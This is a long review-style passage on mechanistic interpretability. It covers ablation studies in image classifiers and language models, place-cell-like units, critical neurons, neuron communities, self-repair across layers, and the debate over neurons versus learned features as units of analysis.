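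Zhou and colleagues' bed filter resembles the specialists in this example, and the early filters that Ghorbani and Zou found resemble the edge filter. Most of the filters in VGG-16 are in between, since each is important to several scenes. This account is plausible but not proven, because nobody has made all three kinds of measurement on the same network. Removing filters at random also gives little information about any one of these filters.

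The studies still lead to different advice. Morcos and colleagues are right that class selectivity is a poor way to find the neurons on which overall performance depends. Removing the bed filter helps to explain why a network calls a photograph a bedroom, which is a different question. Even an ablation effect measured on the whole bedroom class may not apply to a single photograph, which might show little of the bed.

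### Units that resemble place cells

Besides class selectivity, which is a stronger response to some kinds of image than others, neurons can show spatial selectivity, where the response depends on location. Neuroscientists have long studied spatial selectivity in the brain. The activity of place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, depends on where an animal is. A map of a place cell's activity across the floor of an enclosure typically shows a bright patch, similar to some of the heatmaps of small networks. Many researchers consider place cells essential for knowing where one is.

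Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks that had never learned to navigate. They placed a virtual camera at 289 positions in a simulated laboratory and took 24 images in different directions at each, 6,936 in total. They passed the images through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and vision transformers trained to recognise objects, and mapped each unit's average activation at every position.

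Many units met published criteria for place cells. Others met the criteria for head-direction cells, which respond when an animal faces a certain way, or border cells, which respond near walls. Many units fit more than one type. Networks with random weights also contained such units. Luo and colleagues could estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall far better than by guessing, using a simple linear formula fitted to the activations.

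A likely reason is that views change gradually as the camera moves. A filter that responds to large rectangles will be most active near a window and less active further away. If a ReLU sets the weaker responses to zero, the map shows a patch near the window, although the filter only detects rectangles. Hobson's circle classifier received only the two coordinates, so its neurons could respond only to location. But in a network that receives photographs, a neuron's map can look spatial because of what is visible from each place.

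Luo and colleagues then tested whether the spatial units were necessary. They ranked the units by how closely they resembled place, head-direction or border cells, excluded the highest-ranked ones and refitted the linear formula to the rest. The estimates hardly got worse even when they excluded a large share, and excluding the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the formula worsened the estimates more, but some information about position remained.

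Unlike the classifier studies, Luo and colleagues left the network intact. They excluded some of its units from the formula and then refitted it. Suppose units A and B both carry the camera's east-west position, and the formula uses only A. If we exclude A and refit, the new formula uses B and the estimates stay just as good. If we set A to zero and keep the old formula, the estimates fail. Refitting shows that the information is available elsewhere, but only the test with a fixed formula shows what an existing system depends on. Bau and colleagues did not retrain VGG-16 after removing filters, so their results show what that network depended on.

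The reviews the journal eLife published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raise related objections. One reviewer argues that estimating position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. This reviewer would want to see how well a network performs a task such as navigation after losing its spatially tuned units. Another points out that place and head-direction cells in rodents continue to work in the dark, which these vision networks could not explain. The reviewers also doubt that the networks' units are as sharply tuned as real place cells, and note that most of these units also depend on viewing direction.

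Luo and colleagues reply that they intended the networks as a null model, not a model of the brain. A null model is a comparison that shows what to expect when nothing in the system is specialised for space. They reasonably ask researchers to check whether a cell type also appears in the null model before claiming a special role for it. But finding place-like units in a null model does not show that place cells in the brain have no special role, just as finding a bed filter in AlexNet does not show how people recognise beds.

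A ReLU neuron's activation map shows where setting the neuron to zero could affect the output. At positions where the activation is already zero, this ablation changes nothing, so by this measure the neuron has no effect there. Where the neuron is active, the map doesn't show whether it has an effect, or the effect's size or direction. Mean ablation can have an effect even where the activation was zero, because it replaces the zero with a positive value.

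A more direct test would be to train a network to navigate, remove its place-like units without retraining, and compare the resulting errors with those from removing other, equally active units. The comparison would depend on how researchers separate the two groups, and that division is uncertain in the brain. Talpir, Sheintuch and colleagues note in *All active hippocampal pyramidal cells are place cells* that estimates of the share of place cells range from 20% to 90% of recorded neurons, and they question whether a separate group of non-place cells exists. If nearly every active unit in a navigating network were also place-like, researchers would have no suitable comparison group and would have to compare strongly tuned units with weakly tuned ones instead.

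## Evidence from large language models

Language models also depend on some of their parts far more than on others. Some important parts are necessary for producing any sensible text, while others contribute to a single behaviour, such as choosing a word that can follow "an". In models built from many subnetworks, whole subnetworks differ greatly in importance. The evidence comes mostly from removing components. Later layers can make up for part of the loss, which distorts the results in ways that depend on the component's position.

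### Where the neurons are in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier tokens. A block of neurons, called the MLP or feedforward block, then takes the list as input and adds to it. The block works much like a single hidden layer, except that each neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights, one for each number in the list. These weights form one column of the block's output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. The neuron multiplies this column by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 459,000 in total.

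Usually only a few neurons are strongly active on a given token. A neuron that responds to closing brackets in program code, for example, is mostly inactive on a recipe. A neuron's activation is large only if the residual stream closely matches its incoming weights, and the smooth activation functions in these models return values near zero for most negative sums. Many newer models, including Llama, also multiply two weighted sums to obtain each activation, so it is small if either factor is small.

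### A few components that the whole model needs

Researchers had known for some years that single numbers inside a language model can have enormous effects. Qin, Yu and colleagues recount in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) that Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that disabling outlying weights could significantly harm performance. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, very large values that persist across layers at fixed positions. Mengxia Yu and colleagues then identified "super weights", individual weights in the output matrices of MLP blocks whose removal can be catastrophic.

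Qin and colleagues searched for critical neurons in 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the passage's numerical representation 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold.

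This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, masking seven neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.4 to 3.9 million. A model that gave equal probability to every token in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model did much worse than that because, like Hobson's circle classifier after random deletions, it gave high probability to wrong answers. The damage was among the mildest in Qwen2.5-32B, where masking 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101.

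The three largest models scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. When asked for the capital of France, two of them produced rows of backslashes and the third produced garbled characters. The models no longer produced language, so their scores don't show that the masked neurons stored knowledge of mathematics or programming.

Several controls suggest the choice of neurons mattered. In these three models, masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, or by activation or gradient size, did far less damage. The search found the same three neurons in one 70-billion-parameter model for 16 passages in five languages. Neurons found in one version of a model were also critical in versions with different fine-tuning.

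The damage also depended on masking the neurons together. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical neurons, masking any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. Leave-one-out scores would therefore have made all four look nearly irrelevant.

These components may not be neurons in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues report that five critical neurons make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of all neurons in Llama-3-8B, which implies a total of about 226 million. That is nearly 500 times the number of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same design. Most of the critical neurons are in the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, so they are probably individual entries of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

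As another control, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 of the top-ranked outputs of the matrices that feed the MLP neurons. Each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, so setting either to zero silences the neuron. Perplexity rose but stayed below 500 in the three small models they tested. The ranking might have missed a crucial neuron, but the result suggests that these models depend more on a few entries of the residual stream than on a few neurons.

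### Content or a workable range?

A component can be indispensable without carrying any information about the text. It might keep the numbers in the network within the range that later layers received during training. Qin and colleagues provide some evidence on this by multiplying the critical neurons' activations by various factors.

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
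|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Halving the activations made little difference, and reversing their sign did far less damage than setting them to zero. If the activations encoded information about the text, we would expect reversing the sign to do more damage, because it moves each value twice as far from its original as zeroing does. The models seem to depend on having a large value at these positions, and much less on its exact size or even its sign.

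Normalisation offers a possible explanation. Before each block, these models divide the residual stream by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 1,000 and all the others are 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.064. If we set the large entry to zero, the root mean square falls to 1 and the ordinary entries reach the next block almost 16 times larger than usual. Halving the large entry only doubles them, and reversing its sign does not change them. This fits the finding that masking did by far the most damage. The calculation does not explain why reversing the sign did more damage than halving, or why perplexity jumps so sharply between factors of 0.5 and 0.3.

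Qin and colleagues conclude instead that the collapse comes from a loss of semantic information and that the neurons are not just outliers in scale. They found the same damage with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers, which rules out rounding errors but not a dependence on large values. They also report that the normalisation values did not change in any layer after masking. A change of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with such different outputs, unless they compared the normalisation's learned weights, which masking cannot change. When they removed normalisation from one layer at a time in a 16-layer model, masking still raised perplexity above 66,000, but the other layers continued to normalise their inputs.

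On balance, the evidence suggests that the critical components help maintain a workable range. The same components are critical for every text and language tested, whereas a component that carried content should matter more for some texts than for others. Replacing each critical activation with its average would test this more directly. If the model still works normally, it depends on the value being present but not on how it varies. Large values may also help attention heads focus on an uninformative token when there is no useful information to gather, a behaviour known as an attention sink. Qin and colleagues mention this connection as a subject for further research.

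### Small groups that serve one behaviour

Other neurons matter only for particular predictions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. They did not choose the behaviours in advance. Their search had three steps:

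1. For each of about 10 million prompts, they scored neurons by activation times gradient at the last token and kept the top five in each layer. The gradient was that of the log probability of the model's preferred next token.
2. They connected pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. They used a community detection algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, repeated this at six levels of detail, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

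They tested the groups on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after setting neurons to zero. To measure the change, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$ of every possible next token $t$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the original model is certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the altered model gives that token a probability of about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means about 82%. A group passed only if it met three conditions in the same set of layers.

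| Condition | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | the group | at least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | all except the group and "always on" neurons | at most 0.2 |
| The layers are necessary | all except "always on" neurons | at least 0.7 |

The 17 "always on" neurons were among the top five in their layers for more than 20% of prompts. Without the third condition, a group could pass the sufficiency test in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

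One group contains six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel sound after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had succeeded on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053.

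Removing all the neurons in these layers except the "always on" ones gave a median of 3.15, so it did less damage than removing only the six. Some of the other neurons probably make words that cannot follow "an" more likely. The six normally outweigh this effect, but nothing in those layers offsets it when only the six are removed.

The six neurons are also partly interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts, after removing every other neuron in the six layers except those "always on". With all six working, the mean divergence was 0.06. The strongest neuron alone lowered it from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing any one neuron from the full group, even the strongest, left the divergence at 0.07 or below. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Not every group works this way. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron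 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the uncovered prompts imply

The groups passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts, but stricter requirements reduced this share.

| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| at most 128 neurons, at least one layer | 10.3% |
| at most 128 neurons, at least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| at most 128 neurons, at least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| at most 16 neurons, at least one layer | 6.7% |

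Shuffled groups, which kept the original group sizes and layers but exchanged neurons between groups, passed the test on about 3% of prompts, so the method's advantage over this baseline is about seven percentage points. Shuffled groups can pass because, among thousands of groups, some will contain a powerful neuron or a useful combination by chance. Passing also explains only part of a prediction, because the attention heads and the neurons in all untested layers remain active. A prompt that passes in one layer may still depend on thousands of other neurons.

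The other 89.7% of prompts may fail because the model spreads its work over many neurons, but there are other possible reasons. The method examines neurons only at the last token, so it misses a group that processes the numbers in "2+5=" as they appear and combines them later. At each level of detail, it assigns every neuron to a single group, although one neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough to form a group. A prompt also fails if removing a layer's neurons changes the prediction too little, whether because attention performs most of the computation or because other layers compensate.

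Combining six levels of detail in the search gave coverage of 10.3%, compared with 5.7% for the best single level. Using 14 levels raised it only to 10.4%, so finer searches of the same kind would probably add little. The choice of score had a larger effect. In a separate comparison using about one million prompts to find groups, activation times gradient gave coverage of 9.9%, while three scores based only on activation gave 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than shuffled groups. As in the image classifiers, activation was a poor guide to which neurons work together on an output.

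Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found do simple things. They had another language model classify 5,281 groups, and it assigned 42% to common phrases, such as "each other", 20% to suppressing particular words, and 4% to retrieval and computation, though its labels may contain errors. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the groups but 15% of the prompts they covered, because agreement between words is needed so often. Shilov and colleagues suggest that frequent tasks with precise answers may justify dedicated neurons, but note that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

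### Neurons for rare tokens

Neurons that matter only for rare words have little effect on the average loss, just as filters for a single class have little effect on an image classifier's overall accuracy. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, therefore measured the effects on rare tokens separately. In the last MLP block of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the average absolute change in loss. They defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, but excluded the very rarest because their results were erratic.

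Liu and colleagues ranked all the neurons by their influence on rare tokens. About 1% had an unusually large influence and formed a plateau at the top of the ranking. Below the plateau, influence fell with rank following a power law, then dropped rapidly for the many remaining neurons. The same ranking for common tokens had no plateau. They interpret the top group as specialized for rare tokens.

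The ranking does not fully support this interpretation. Even though the two curves have different shapes, the neurons that rank highest for rare tokens could still strongly influence common ones. Checking this would require comparing each neuron's effects on both. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a neuron can rank highly by making rare tokens harder to predict.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether the rare-token neurons form a separate module. The activations of these neurons were more closely related than those of random neurons. Describing 95% of the variation took 72% to 81% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are coordinated but do not form distinct clusters. The evidence against clusters is weak. A standard measure of clustering was higher for the rare-token neurons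 in all five models listed, often about twice as high, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. The evidence that rare tokens have no dedicated route through the attention heads is stronger, since removing selected heads affected the neurons no more than removing random heads.

### Uneven experts in Mixtral 8x7B

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can examine how work is divided among units larger than neurons. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Each expert is a whole MLP block, and a small network called a router selects two of the eight for each token. Dixit and colleagues calculated the Shapley values of all 256 experts on addition, subtraction, multiplication, naming capital cities and identifying five languages.

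One expert stood out on every task. It is in what Dixit and colleagues call layer 1, apparently the second layer, because they count from zero and note that it is not the input layer. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect. This expert may contain a component like the critical ones in other models, and unusually large values in its output would support this. The router may also simply select it most often. Counting how often the router selects each expert would help to distinguish importance from frequent use.

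The important layers differed between tasks. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while recalling capitals relied mostly on the first and last. In layers 0 to 5, experts that contributed to one task tended to contribute to all of them. In later layers, experts contributed similarly to related tasks, such as addition and subtraction, but not to tasks from different domains.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them. They ranked the experts by their contributions to the arithmetic tasks and removed experts from either end of the ranking.

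| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| the least important | slight increase |
| the 5 least important | 4% lower |
| the 70 least important | 14% lower |
| the most important | about as much lower as for the 70 least important |
| the 40 most important | falls to zero |

The number of experts removed cannot explain the collapse, because removing the bottom 70 did far less damage than removing the top 40. Removing 40 random experts, matched for layer, would be a stricter comparison. If the top 40 include most of the experts in a few layers, removing them could disable those layers entirely, and removing any of many other sets that include most of a layer's experts might be equally damaging.

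The ranking also came from exercises containing only numbers, while GSM8K requires the model to understand a written problem. Some of the lowest-ranked experts may support reading rather than arithmetic, which could explain part of the 14% loss. To save time, Dixit and colleagues used a version of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the exact figures may differ for the full version.

### How later layers compensate

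When a component of a transformer is missing, the later layers receive a changed residual stream, and their responses can reduce the damage. This is called self-repair, although no weights change and it happens within a single forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays.

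The study compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in this score when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be larger because later layers lose an input that they rely on. The two effects were only weakly related in most of the network.

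McGrath and colleagues found two ways a model compensates for a missing attention layer. First, a later attention layer can contribute more, as layer 20 did in their examples when layer 18 was removed. They called this the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the preferred word, but they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the word is missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

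Suppose, for example, that an attention layer adds 5 to a word's score and later MLP blocks respond by subtracting 2, which leaves a score of 3. When we remove the attention layer, the MLP blocks stop subtracting and a second attention layer adds a new 1.5. The score falls to 1.5, so the total effect of the removal is 1.5, or 30% of the direct effect. The other 3.5, or 70%, is restored, but only 1.5 of it comes from a backup. The remaining 2 comes from the end of the MLP blocks' opposition, as in Ahmad and colleagues' explanation of apparent compensation. The 70% figure therefore overstates the model's backup capacity. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks.

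The model was trained without dropout, which disables random neurons during training, so dropout cannot be the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate failures, but they did not test this.

Later evidence shows that layers also oppose one another when no part of the model has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, while layers further apart usually did not oppose each other. If two layers add vectors of equal length with a similarity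 of −0.2, the second undoes a fifth of what the first added.

Training produces this pattern. It was absent from the model OLMo 7B after 5% of training, began to appear by 21%, and grew stronger afterwards. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Removing a layer would therefore also remove much of the correction that follows it, which makes the layer's total effect smaller than its direct effect. The pattern does not account for every form of compensation, because GPT-2 lacks it, yet GPT-2 small has the backup attention heads that help complete the sentences about Mary and John.

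Compensation affects some removal studies more than others, because it depends on how many layers follow the removed component and how they respond. The neurons that Liu and colleagues studied were in the last MLP block, where no later layer can compensate. A ranking by total effect can place a middle-layer component too low if later layers restore most of its contribution. This may be one reason Qin and colleagues found critical components mainly in the outer layers. Similarly, a group in the middle of the network could fail Shilov and colleagues' necessity test because later layers repair the prediction, which would lower the measured coverage.

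Removing many components at once can instead make one component seem too important. The first few removals may do little damage while backups remain, and a later one may do severe damage because it disables the last backup. The loss from removing Mixtral's top 40 experts therefore may not equal the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Shapley values partly account for this by averaging each expert's effect over networks in which different backups are missing, but they don't show which expert replaces which.

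McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers on factual prompts in one model, so their 70% figure should not serve as a correction factor for single neurons. Reporting each neuron's direct and total effects side by side would be more informative. If the direct effect is large and the total effect small, researchers then need to find out whether later layers replaced the neuron's contribution or merely stopped opposing it.

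## Whether the neuron is the right unit to analyse

The studies so far mostly divide a layer's effect among its neurons. Dividing the same effect among combinations of neurons might show a different degree of unevenness. A finding that a few neurons account for most of a layer's effect may therefore depend on the choice of unit as well as on the network.

### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (1, 0) and output weights (1, 0). Their contributions to the output are 1 and 0, so the first neuron supplies the whole output of 1. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, each becomes (0.707, 0.707), and the contributions become 0.5 and 0.5. The output is still 1, but the index of distributed computation has risen from 0 to 1.

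The same holds for any activations $h$, output weights $v$ and rotation $Q$:

$$(Qv) \cdot (Qh) = v \cdot h$$

Changing the axes changes the individual contributions but not their sum. We can even concentrate the whole output on one axis by pointing that axis along the output weights. The other axes then contribute nothing for any input.

The usual argument for analysing individual neurons is that a layer of ReLU neurons has a privileged basis, which means that its architecture treats some axes differently from others. Suppose the sums entering two neurons are 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we rotate the sums by 45 degrees first, they become 1.41 and 0, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Each neuron switches on and off separately, which is a good reason to describe the computation neuron by neuron. But the next layer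 can use any combination of activations, so a neuron need not have a meaning of its own.

The reply fails for a transformer's residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on the stream's entries one by one. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so we could rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to match, and get the same outputs. Root-mean-square normalisation does not prevent this, because rotation preserves a vector's length and we can merge the normalisation's learned weights into the next matrix.

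Most of the critical components that Qin and colleagues found are probably entries of the residual stream, so how critical each one seems depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 1,000. In suitably rotated coordinates, it becomes a value of about 15.6 in every entry, and masking any one of them would hardly matter. The model depends on the large vector in both cases, but it seems to depend on a single component only in the original coordinates. Even so, training put this large value on one axis, possibly because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight separately, which can favour particular axes even where the architecture does not.

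### Do neurons match concepts better than random directions?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used rotation to test whether it makes sense to assign a concept to a single neuron. An earlier study had found that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as individual neurons, which would mean that the neurons' own axes are not special.

In "Network Dissection" (2017), Bau and colleagues examined the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Their test images had labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each filter, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions showing each concept. They counted a filter as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered. After a random rotation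 of the layer's activations, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it and classify images exactly as before. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while one has far more neurons that match recognisable concepts. The 4% threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area, but it was the same before and after rotation. More importantly, a random rotation mixes all 256 filters, so the result shows only that the neurons' axes match concepts better than random axes do. Carefully chosen directions might match them better still.

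### More features than neurons

Features may correspond to directions that span several neurons, because this lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. This is known as superposition. For example, a layer that outputs two numbers can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later neuron can detect a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights and applying a ReLU.

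If only the first feature is present, the three later neurons receive sums of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and return 1, 0 and 0, as they should. If the first two features are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87) and the later neurons return 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

Each of the three features changes the first number in the layer, so no single feature would describe it correctly. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such a neuron can contribute strongly to many outputs without having a single meaning. But a neuron that seems polysemantic may have one function that observers have not recognised. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalising across related patterns.

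A small average contribution can also be misleading if the feature is rare. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's score on one input in a thousand and nothing otherwise, while another adds 0.01 every time. Their average contributions are 0.005 and 0.01, so the first neuron ranks lower, although some answers may depend on it completely. If we average the squared contributions instead, the first neuron's value is 250 times the second's.

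### The case for learned features

If features are spread over several neurons, it may be better to learn the directions that represent them. The best direct evidence that people find such directions clearer comes from image classifiers. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with learned directions from the same layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, approximated the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten directions with no negative entries, and kept the direction that was strongest on the largest number of images.

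Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs, with similar categories in both sets where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
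| Photographs and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The learned directions did better in all three experiments, and their advantage grew with depth. Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. They caution that the test measures how alike the images look, which is only a loose proxy for whether anyone understands the feature. Participants could also sometimes solve it by recognising a category, such as fish, without identifying what the neuron responds to, and matching the categories only partly fixed this. Participants scored well above chance on neurons, so many neurons must have responded to something people could see.

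Colin and colleagues also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured how much the image's class score fell. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a neuron did, except in the first group of layers. They conclude that the network relies more on the learned directions than on individual neurons. But a direction can include activity from many neurons, so removing it may remove more of the signal. Comparing neurons and directions with the same total activity would test this.

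Learned features also depend on how researchers train the second network, so analysing features instead of neurons involves several choices about training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data and model can yield different concepts. *SAEBench* (2025) finds that larger sets of features generally reconstruct activations better and contain features that are easier to interpret, but that in some designs they isolate concepts less well. The training penalty can also affect the size of a feature's contribution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an L1 penalty rewards smaller feature activations even when the features are active on the same inputs.

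### The case for neurons

Much recent research on language models has used learned features, on the assumption that single neurons are too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

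They scored a circuit $C$ by replacing everything outside it with its average activation. If $m(C)$ is the average margin in favour of the correct verb, $m(M)$ the margin of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin when every unit is at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

For example, if these margins are 3.8, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the circuit's units to their average activations and leaves everything else working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues chose units using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs.

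Earlier work had treated the outputs that each MLP block adds to the residual stream as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores and removed most of the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They suggest this is because the elementwise nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis that the outputs lack. The activation scores were also more extreme, so fewer units were needed to account for the same total effect.

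They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which runs the model normally but treats some nonlinear factors, including the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, as constants when computing gradients. It also halves the credit where the model multiplies two quantities. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, activation times gradient assigns 6 to each factor, or 12 in total, and halving restores the correct sum. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas they used ten for integrated gradients.

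With RelP, about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two different words as two, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues also found much smaller circuits with activations than with block outputs in two Gemma 2 models. RelP was less clearly better in a separate benchmark that used whole attention heads and MLP blocks, where its average error of 0.08 was the same as a simpler gradient method's.

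Sparse circuits can still be hard to understand. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model used 257 neurons with high scores. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory blog post, points out that this account relies on hand-picked, easily interpreted neurons. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, which gave the labels some support, but no tested strength of the "state" group changed the model's first choice. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

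Other work suggests that the same neurons can stay important during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counted how many top-ranked neurons were needed to account for at least half of the control over agreement in a model with about a billion parameters. The count was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. All 21 were already among the 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training. The paper concludes that agreement generally needs fewer neurons as training continues, although these counts show that the decline is not always steady.

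Training can also make neurons better units of analysis. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to have sparse neurons. In this model, a circuit of 11 neurons predicted the word "eat" in a story with a faithfulness of 0.95. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons achieved this score. An ordinary model may not have such small circuits.

### Learned features that copy neurons

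Some learned features closely match individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP block using a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. They defined a neuron feature as one whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers of four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of all features but 58% to 83% of feature activations.

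They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features per transcoder | Found in both | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Most features that appeared in both smaller transcoders matched single neurons. In the largest pair, slightly more than half of the shared features did not, so features that appear in both transcoders are not always copies of single neurons. The features that matched neurons also accounted for nearly all the agreement between the transcoder and the original block on how small changes in the input affect the output. These features alone gave an alignment score of about 0.3, the same as all features together, while the remaining features alone gave about 0.05.

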